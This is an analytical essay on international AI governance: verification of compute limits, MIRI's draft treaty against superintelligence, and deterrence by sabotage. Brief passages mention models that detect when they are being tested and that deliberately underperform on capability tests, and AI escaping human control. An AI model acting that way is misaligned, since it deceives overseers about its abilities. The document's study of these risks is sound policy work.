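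### Whether a bloc calms a race

Belfield argues that an allied project would reassure rivals because it would be hard to misuse in secret. An American president planning a surprise attack with advanced AI would have to persuade or deceive many partners. The project would also have to tell its members when each training run would start, how long the run would last and how much compute it would use. Some of this information could be passed on to Beijing without revealing how the model works. If the project had a comfortable lead, it would also have time for safety tests.

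The first of these arguments is doubtful because allies can block a surprise attack only if they have some control over how Washington uses the finished system, and Belfield expects them to have no formal say. NATO's consensus rule does not stop the United States from fighting alone with its own forces. Requiring allied approval for each training run would let partners block new models, but not the use of one that the United States already had.

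NATO's history is mixed. West Germany joined in May 1955, and within days the Soviet Union and its allies formed the Warsaw Pact. The new alliance may have changed less than the timing suggests, because the Cold War was well under way and Moscow already controlled most of those countries' armies. Among its own members, NATO eased tensions by letting West Germany rearm without frightening France into an arms race. An allied AI project could do the same for countries that might otherwise start competing national programmes, but most people worry more about a race with China.

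Belfield accepts that China could feel threatened by the partnership, which would extend export controls that already keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips. A state that expected to lose the race would have to accept American dominance, make an agreement, or threaten the project with sanctions, sabotage or even military strikes.

*Racing to the Precipice* models safety as the leader's lead divided by enmity. By this formula, pooling resources makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5 before the partnership, so safety is 0.4. If the partnership raises the lead to 0.3 but the Chinese reaction raises enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33. If openness limits enmity to 0.6, safety rises to 0.5. Chinese developers are now close behind, so a large increase in the lead is harder to achieve than Belfield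 assumed in 2024. A larger lead would also make sabotage more tempting, which the formula ignores.

The order of Belfield's phases makes a hostile reaction more likely. China would have to watch the bloc take the best chips and absorb its competitors through four phases before anyone offered it a monitoring agreement. The Baruch Plan would have required similar patience from the Soviet Union. The partners in Belfield's plan could offer Beijing some reassurance much earlier by sharing edited versions of the training schedules and safety assessments that the pilot project would already produce. This would give away relatively little, because the pilot would be smaller and less valuable than anything that followed.

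## Monitoring AI data centres without exposing their secrets

Belfield leaves monitoring agreements with adversaries until the last phase of the allied project, but somebody would have to design the monitoring well before then. Daley's demanding test case is an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors check it. Both countries could keep developing AI, and each would get warning of what the other was building. In return, each would have to let outsiders collect evidence in and around its most valuable data centres.

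*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into two tasks. Monitors have to confirm that declared computing is what the operator says it is, and rule out large amounts of undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres. Much of the technology for the first task is still experimental, while the second depends more on satellites, sales records and people.

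### Finding the sites

Governments can begin searching for data centres without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, five of which need little or no access to the suspected country. Satellites can spot cooling units and deliveries of equipment, and infrared cameras can detect heat. Governments can also study electricity use, customs records and large payments for chips, and encourage insiders to report violations.

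Large clusters need a lot of electricity, so monitoring power use can help a government find them. If each chip and its share of the cooling and networking draws 1.4 kilowatts, 10,000 chips need 14 megawatts, about as much as a small town. Many factories use that much too, so power readings can show where to look but seldom confirm that a site is a data centre. Someone hiding a data centre could also build it underground, put it inside a power station or pump its heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data centre on the seabed, which nobody had seriously investigated before. It is also unclear whether anyone could build one there big enough to train a leading model.

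In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour putting more effort into tracking chips than into looking for buildings. Few companies can make the best chips, so monitors could start at the factory and follow each batch to its destination.

Some monitoring can be done without a treaty. The IAEA maintains a database that is updated twice a day with news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology. Analysts check this material against what governments declare. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, thinks independent researchers could build a public version for AI fairly soon. It would miss a great deal, but governments would not have to give up anything.

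### Counting the chips

How accurate the count has to be depends on how few chips a violation needs. Take a run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly what the most powerful models of 2024 required according to Wasil and colleagues, on 10,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

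This assumes that every chip is used for the run the whole time, and that 4 × 10^14 is the speed each chip achieves in practice. The advertised speed is usually much higher, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a country has bought a million of these chips. Inspectors find 960,000 of them in declared data centres and see proof that 20,000 more were scrapped. The remaining 20,000 are only 2 per cent of the total, but they could complete the run in about two weeks.

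Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as ready to use, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous coverage. An auditor could avoid some travel by directing a live video tour from abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as relatively established but still relatively invasive.

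Chips could also report their own location. A monitor would send a chip a message from several servers and time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could make a chip in one country appear to be in another. This method therefore probably needs chips that resist tampering better than existing ones do.

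The institutional obstacle may be larger than the technical one. Krawec rates the feasibility of formal hardware inventories as low for now because no international body has the power to demand them.

### Recording what the chips do

An inspector who has counted 10,000 chips still doesn't know whether the operator is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which an operator keeps a register of everything its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The 10^25 run would use about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 0.8 per cent of the 876 million that an operator with 100,000 chips has in a year. Even if the register explained 99 per cent of the operator's computing, the remaining 1 per cent would be enough for the run.

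Someone also has to check that the register is true. One way is to use security features inside the chip. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted and can sign a statement about the software it is running. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that it can protect the privacy of the people whose data the chip handles while letting others check the code remotely. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the successor to the institute where Shulman worked.)

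These features are already on sale, but a government that relies on them has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever manages the keys. The Chinese government is unlikely to trust an American chip that much, and the US government would have similar doubts about a Chinese one. FAR.AI, a research organisation, says in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and generally can't handle the largest models at scale.

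A second approach is to monitor the cables and leave the AI chips untouched. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that would work roughly as follows.

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving the servers. They turn each piece into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data but doesn't reveal the data.
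2. The monitoring country receives the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the monitoring country picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data to a sealed facility with no outside connection.
4. Computers in the facility check the data against the hashes, repeat the work and release an answer in a form both sides agreed beforehand, such as "match" or "no match".

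Neither country has to trust the other's processors, because each supplies some of its own and the two sets check each other's results. The operator also gets a copy of everything a tap sends out, so it can detect leaks. Guards and cameras would still have to watch the equipment, and inspectors would need to examine the wiring. Cankaya's design targets are for the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. Cankaya published the draft partly so that specialists could point out its flaws.

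Sensors are less intrusive. A power meter on a rack of chips shows only roughly what the chips are doing, which helps protect the host's secrets. FAR.AI reports early work on using power readings to distinguish training from other tasks. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a state trying to disguise its work, but think it might be feasible if the host temporarily lets monitors see its code, so they can learn what readings each kind of work produces.

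Monitors could instead make a large training run impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Groups that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, whereas a group running a trained model to answer questions only has to send out text. A connection that carries one megabyte a second, for example, could send 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, but would take 23 days to send a full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the speed limit would need a wide margin.

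Methods that control chips require more from the host country than access. Chips that report to a foreign monitor might also let that monitor switch them off, shutting down part of the host's economy. Baker and colleagues want any enforcement step carried out this way to require approval from several parties.

### Re-running a sample

Repeating all the work would need a second set of data centres as large as the first, but monitors can check a small random sample instead. If 1 per cent of an operator's records are false, monitors who check 300 of them at random have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one false record. That chance is almost the same whether the operator has a hundred thousand records or a hundred million.

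The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict which records the monitors will choose, that every record covers a similar amount of work, and that re-running a false record always exposes it. Different assumptions would change the odds considerably.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that a re-run exposes a false record | Records checked | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
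| 1 per cent | 100 per cent | 300 | 95 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 50 per cent | 300 | 78 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 per cent | 300 | 26 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 per cent | 3,000 | 95 per cent |

A secret run is easier to catch if it is done quickly than if it is spread over a long period. If the operator with 100,000 chips used 10,000 of them for the secret run for a month and recorded them as doing something else, a tenth of that month's records would be false, and 30 checks would give a 96 per cent chance of finding one. If the operator spread the same run over a year, less than 1 per cent of the records would be false, and the monitors would need hundreds of checks for the same chance.

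Honest records can also fail a check, because computers round off numbers and the order of a sum can affect the result. A machine that keeps three significant figures turns 1,000 + 4 into 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. AI chips do many sums in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. According to FAR.AI, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype in May 2026 that overcomes this problem when a finished model answers questions. For training, *OVIG* (2026) accepts small differences up to a boundary set by experiment. Widening the boundary reduces false alarms but leaves more room for cheating.

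If one honest record in a thousand fails its check, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. An operator caught cheating could blame a fault, and a monitor that treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors and agree on a series of increasingly detailed investigations to determine whether a failure was a fault or cheating.

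The re-runs also need a place that both countries trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) proposes a "mutually verified data center", which both sides would inspect and could be on neutral ground. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the shared building unnecessary. They let an operator prove a claim mathematically, such as that a run stayed below a limit, without showing the data behind it. Producing such a proof used to take many orders of magnitude more computing than the work itself. FAR.AI reports that researchers have been reducing this overhead for models answering questions, and *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that the proofs can also work for training.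 However, a proof covers only the computing that an operator discloses.

### Asking the staff

Training a leading model involves many people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. Financial rewards can encourage people to come forward. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch.

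A secret project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. If each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others, a project with 200 insiders has an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year and one with 20 has an 18 per cent chance. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely, or stop them from contacting monitors. Regular in-person interviews would give employees a chance to speak, but a state would have to let foreign officials question its scientists in private.

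Secret projects will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for systems like those of 2024, but that it may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. It would also be hard to confirm that a government intent on cheating had not trained a version that doesn't refuse.

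### What is ready and what has to be built

| Method | State of development | What the host has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, customs and financial data | In use for other purposes | Little or nothing |
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately | Foreign staff inside data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Could start with little preparation | Private contact with its staff |
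| Network taps and re-running samples | Designs and early prototypes | Taps on its cables, guards, a shared facility |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation | Foreign-approved devices beside its chips |
| Security features that both sides can trust inside new chips | Unsolved technical problems | Replacement of some existing chips |

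Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years, published in November 2024, was for a sealed processor that could compare a chip's memory with the work its operator had declared. In May 2026 FAR.AI still described many verification methods as not ready to deploy at scale, so governments should probably count the two years from when somebody pays for a serious effort.

Harack and colleagues think states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after about five years of serious work. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the short term, because physical access can often replace missing technology. The two views are compatible, since a country that would let inspectors live in its data centres could have a fairly strong system soon, while one that wants to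 keep its secrets has to wait until the missing technology is developed.

Harack and colleagues base their estimate on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and armed forces and intelligence agencies use the same chips for secret work that a treaty might also have to cover. The political side of the estimate is less certain than the technical side, because five years of serious effort would require rivals to fund and test equipment together before they had agreed on what to limit.

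### When better monitoring means better spying

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would be easier to manage if engineers could build sensors that reveal only whether a state is complying. Daley doubts that better monitoring will necessarily ease it. The AI tools that search monitoring data for a banned run can also find things the host never agreed to disclose. Even if the data only confirm that each run was legal, a series of these confirmations may show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment. Records of which chips were out of action indicate how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine either with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, and can keep the data to analyse again with better AI in five years.

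A better monitor can therefore make agreement less likely by strengthening the feedback loop that Daley expects. In that loop, states restrict access because they fear spying, and the resulting doubt leads other states to demand more access.

The conclusion depends on whether the ability to extract secrets improves faster than the ability to detect cheating. In the earlier inspection example, an agreement saved the host 25 and the host lost secrets worth 10 through visits to its factories, leaving it 15 better off. If new analysis let the visitors extract secrets worth 30 from the same visits, the host would end up 5 worse off and refuse. But better analysis might also let the monitors detect cheating just as reliably from half as many visits. If that halved the loss of secrets to 15, the host would still gain 10. Daley's loop therefore describes a serious risk, but an agreement could avoid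 it by reducing access whenever detection improves. The treaty would have to require these reductions, because inspectors rarely volunteer to give up access.

Daley wants each monitoring channel to have "filterability", meaning that the host can check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. It also helps to be able to measure how much information leaks. Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem with warheads. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of revealing designs had for more than fifty years prevented states from using any method of confirming that a warhead was genuine. The paper proposes measuring privacy by how much an inspector learns from a check, given what they already knew.

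The same idea applies to a compute limit. Suppose a monitor thinks that the size of a rival's training run is equally likely to fall in any of 16 ranges, and only the top one is illegal. A report naming the range would give the monitor four bits of information, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one range out of 16. If the monitor learns only that the run was legal, it rules out one range and gains about 0.09 bits. But a monitor that could ask whether the run fell below each of the 15 boundaries between ranges would learn which range it was in.

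Researchers have begun to test this kind of restraint on AI. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that showed how to measure and reduce leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Success in those tasks doesn't show that a whole system would protect secrets from a hostile state, which could combine the answers from many checks with its own intelligence. Daley would test for this using repeated questions and outside data.

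Related experiments concern the testing of finished models. OpenMined, a non-profit, works on ways to test a model without showing it to the testers or showing the testers' questions to the developer. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) cites a demonstration of this mutual privacy by OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But a company and a friendly government have much less reason to attack each other's systems than the United States and China would.

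Daley also wants joint panels to test how a cheat might defeat the system, using threats both sides specified in advance. Otherwise opponents could treat every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement can't work, as they did with muffled nuclear tests.

### Ways around a compute limit

None of the methods for checking records covers undeclared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which develops the network taps in more detail, places hidden computing outside its scope. In an online discussion of the wider design, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that it would fail if a government and its companies could build data centres without the other side knowing. The respondent agreed and said the solutions looked more political than technical. The rest of the monitoring therefore depends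 on first having a good count of chips.

Spreading a run across many sites makes the sites harder to find. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example could be split among twenty sites of 500 chips, each drawing only 0.7 megawatts. Coordinating the sites takes more time and skill than running a single cluster, but Scher and Thiergart expect the methods to improve. They warn that monitors might have to watch data centres with as few as 5,000 chips, and possibly smaller ones. Lowering the size limit brings in more ordinary businesses and universities, so foreign monitors would need access to far more of a country's economy.

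More efficient algorithms weaken the limit. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years 1,250 chips could do in 29 days what 10,000 chips once did in the same time. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, or try to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how they might check compliance with such restrictions. Laboratories could keep records of important work and hand over selected ones on request, or accept auditors in their offices, which would provide better evidence but meet more resistance. Outside testers could look for models more capable than their declared training would explain. But researchers can't yet reliably predict how capable a model should be, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

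Monitors may also miss abilities that a model gains after its main training run. In some later training, the model mostly attempts problems and learns from the results, and much of that computing looks like ordinary use. To catch this training, monitors would have to keep track of every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one well-guarded data centre and watching that centre closely. Their approach can't work for models whose weights anyone can download.

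### Choosing what to limit

Governments could instead try to limit models' abilities directly. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so a better model has a lower score. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another. The geometric mean of the two is one quarter and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words. Unlike a count of FLOP, perplexity would reflect improvements from better algorithms.

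However, perplexity is an incomplete measure of a model's capability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, may make it much more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while continuing to make its models more capable.

Perplexity would also be harder for a rival government to verify. The monitors would need secret test texts that the developer had not trained on, and proof that they were testing the developer's best model and that it was not deliberately doing badly. A compute limit can at least give monitors warning while a run is still under way, because they can look for the physical chips and their power supply. Daley points out that monitors get no warning if they discover a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Compute is therefore the better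 trigger for an inspection, even though it is a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting model will be. Tests of the model itself, using several measures, could then decide whether the developer may continue. The host would have to accept intrusion first into its data centres and then into the models they produce.

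## A draft treaty against superintelligence and its enforcement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which states would cap AI training, open their data centres to foreign inspectors and tolerate attacks on any country that tried to build superintelligence. All four authors work at MIRI, whose *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades.

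The draft has fifteen articles, each with precedents and most with a commentary, and leaves many details to annexes that governments would have to write. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium based partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is similar to the 2025 draft, and its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law".

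### Who would have to join

A halt would fail without both leading AI powers, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and no one else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore starts with these two countries and relies on them to press others to join. Other countries would also have a reason to join because only members could own large numbers of AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, could accept inspection without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

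The United States would give up its lead, and China would give up its chance to overtake. In return, each would get assurance that the other was not building something that could destroy or dominate it.

Article I of the draft treaty commits members not to develop superintelligence, to stop anyone in their territory from doing so, and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members. It is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got nuclear weapons, but a single superintelligence built anywhere would defeat the draft treaty.

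The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so members would presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits was aimed at superintelligence. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed treating national uranium mines the same way.

### Limits on training and chips

Under Article IV, anyone could carry out a training run of less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would read the code and check that it used only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP.

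These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ceiling, which people could go on using. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty and START I as agreements that set limits below what the parties already had. As a precedent for a numerical limit, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

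Article V covers any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have 120 days to list all these clusters and move them to declared sites, and would update the list every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

The size of the cluster follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 achieves about 10^15 operations a second in practice, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. They would reach the monitored level in

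10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week,

but would need two years to reach 10^24. A secret site with 1,000 H100s would get there in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Governments would have to find the smaller clusters in their own countries using sales records and police powers, while foreign inspectors checked that they were trying.

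Article VII allows most of the monitoring methods already described, from resident inspectors to re-running samples of work. If the monitors cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the operator has to switch it off. Since many of the less intrusive methods are not ready, a host would at first often have to choose between accepting inspectors and switching off its chips.

### What the articles take from a state

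An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections, keep the registers and propose new limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Other members would have little say. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would bind everyone as soon as the United States and China agreed on it. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can keep up with the technology, and they expect the Council might admit other powerful states. Even so, a country such as France would be accepting a lower rank than it has in the UN Security Council, where it holds a veto.

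| Article | What members accept | Prerogative limited | Main precedents cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV: training | A ceiling, and foreign approval of medium-sized runs | Secrecy, control of national technology | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, START I |
| V: chip sites | A register of chips and their transfer to declared sites | Closed territory, secrecy | Washington Naval Treaty, START I |
| VI: chip production | Monitors in factories, approval of sales | Closed territory, control of trade | INF Treaty, Non-Proliferation Treaty |
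| VII: chip use | Continuous monitoring, possibly remote shut-off | Closed territory, secrecy | IAEA safeguards, START I |
| VIII: research | Bans or supervision for some research | Control of national science | No treaty, but American secrecy laws |
| IX: checks on research | Interviews with scientists, foreign auditors in some organisations | Secrecy | IAEA Additional Protocol |
| X: inspections and intelligence | Entry to suspected sites within 24 hours, no interference with satellites | Closed territory, the right to refuse a visit | Chemical Weapons Convention, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
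| XI: disputes | Rulings and penalties from the Council | Veto, except for Council members | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII: protective actions | No retaliation for a justified attack | Independent command of forces | UN Charter |
| XV: withdrawal | A year's notice and the removal or destruction of large chip clusters | The right to leave on its own terms | Chemical Weapons Convention, Outer Space Treaty |

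The precedents are strongest for inspection and data exchange. For limits on research, Scher and colleagues cite domestic laws, wartime missions and the voluntary guidelines that biologists adopted at Asilomar in California in 1975. They cite a protocol on blinding lasers as an example of a treaty that dealt with a weapon early, but it bans the use and transfer of these lasers, not their development.

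The withdrawal clause is also stricter than any precedent in the paper. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave on 90 days' notice. A state leaving this agreement would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. The other members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. The clause addresses Gubrud's fear that states would walk out of a weak regime during a crisis, but a government determined to leave would probably ignore the notice requirement.

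### From suspicion to response

Suppose a member outside the Council has hidden 1,000 H100s in a warehouse and begun an illegal training run. The case could go as follows under the draft's powers alone.

1. An engineer at the warehouse reports the run through the technical body's confidential channel. Members have to protect the engineer from retaliation and offer asylum to the engineer's family as well.
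2. The technical body passes the report to the United States and China, which check it against satellite pictures and other intelligence.
3. The United States formally raises a concern. The suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
4. The explanation is unconvincing, so the United States asks for a challenge inspection. If China agrees, the government has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
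5. Inspectors find the run, or the government turns them away. The Council can then order closer monitoring, demand the chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions.
6. If the run continues, any member with credible evidence may sabotage the site, seize the chips or bomb them. It has to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
7. The Council reviews the attack and may penalise the attacker if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed.

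The inspectors would arrive about six days after the United States first complained. If the engineer had reported the run on its first day, it would by then be roughly halfway to 10^24 FLOP. Reaching that figure would be a violation but probably not a disaster, since many existing models took more compute to train. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same chips over three years. With 10,000 chips it would take about four months, which still leaves time for the whole procedure. The low ceiling therefore leaves room for considerable delay, as long as training methods do not improve much.

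The procedure works much less well if the warehouse is in China or the United States. The Council can approve an inspection, confirm a violation or call for sanctions only by consensus, and the draft does not exclude the accused country from the decision. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, whereas blocking one under the Chemical Weapons Convention takes three-quarters of the council.

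Protective actions, however, need no approval in advance. The accused power could therefore veto everything except an attack on itself, and the attacker could later veto any finding against it. This is a serious flaw in a treaty meant to keep the two countries from fighting. A possible remedy comes from the INF Treaty, which gave each side a quota of short-notice visits that the other could not vote down. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, and negotiators could turn that cap into a guaranteed quota for both Council members.

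### Sanctions, force and the violator who succeeds

Under Article XII, states should try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, except in emergencies. Sanctions take time, and their record is mixed. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite the sanctions that followed.

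If these measures fail, or there is no time for them, states could use cyberattacks or military strikes. They would have to limit harm to civilians wherever practical and stop once the project had ended, and they could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Scher and colleagues think an explicit rule deters violators better than an unspoken threat and makes it easier to judge whether an attacker is abusing the rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called in 2023 for governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

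The legal basis for strikes is weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Members could agree not to treat such strikes as aggression, but that agreement would not bind non-members, and even a member whose data centre had just been bombed would judge for itself whether the attack was "measured". The draft's examples include Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

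All these penalties have to come before the violator builds superintelligence, because afterwards, as Shulman and Armstrong warned, it might withstand any sanctions. If nuclear deterrence survived, as James Fearon expects in the RAND and Perry World House volume, the violator still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But that rival might not be able to make the violator give up its AI, and nuclear weapons would not help if the violator had lost control of the AI.

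MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which makes an action costly even if it works, from deterrence by denial, which makes it likely to fail. States have to rely mainly on denial against superintelligence. In the earlier inspection example, a cheater who stood to gain 360 if undetected and lose 40 if caught would be deterred only if the chance of being caught was at least 0.9. With superintelligence, the other side also has to stop the project. If monitors have a 0.95 chance of finding it in time and states then have a 0.8 chance of stopping it, the combined chance is only 0.76. The cheater's loss from being stopped would then have to rise from 40 to about 114 to deter it.

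Scher and colleagues would say that the gain of 360 is not real, because a state that built superintelligence would probably be destroyed along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. Protective actions are meant for governments that do not believe it, which are also the ones least likely to sign.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that rivals would stop each other from building superintelligence even without a treaty. A state that saw another approaching superintelligence would sabotage the project. It might begin secretly, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think governments could make it stable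 enough to prevent a race.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* how mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur acts before a rival finishes its AI project. Sabotage can therefore deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. Large data centres are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of chips is easy to interrupt. Spies and military hackers already have orders to prepare for such operations against rivals, so the simplest form of MAIM needs no agreement, though more stable forms would add inspection.

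Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept that mutual sabotage may be the default outcome, but say it would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt what the other was doing. Article XII would put much the same threat into a treaty, so the two proposals differ less over whether to use force than over when to use it.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research as the trigger, meaning a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation. MIRI objects that this is dangerously late. AI already helps with research, and its share of the work can grow gradually, without any step that clearly justifies an attack. Developers cannot predict exactly what their own next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less than they do. States could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but they would need those inspections to know when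 to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a rival months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no country has shut down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a blackout, but a laboratory could hand over more of its research to AI without anyone outside knowing.

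Sabotage may also do too little damage. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. In exercises that MIRI describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also object that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked. They argue that since defiance at least offers a chance of success, the threat of losing the programme is not enough to make a state stop.

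Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant state would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research and reveal its intentions. They add that states could reserve the worst threats for the riskiest methods, to push rivals towards safer ones. This makes sabotage a plausible way to slow a rival down. It is less convincing as a way to prevent superintelligence, though Hendrycks and Khoja do not think MAIM has to do that to be useful.

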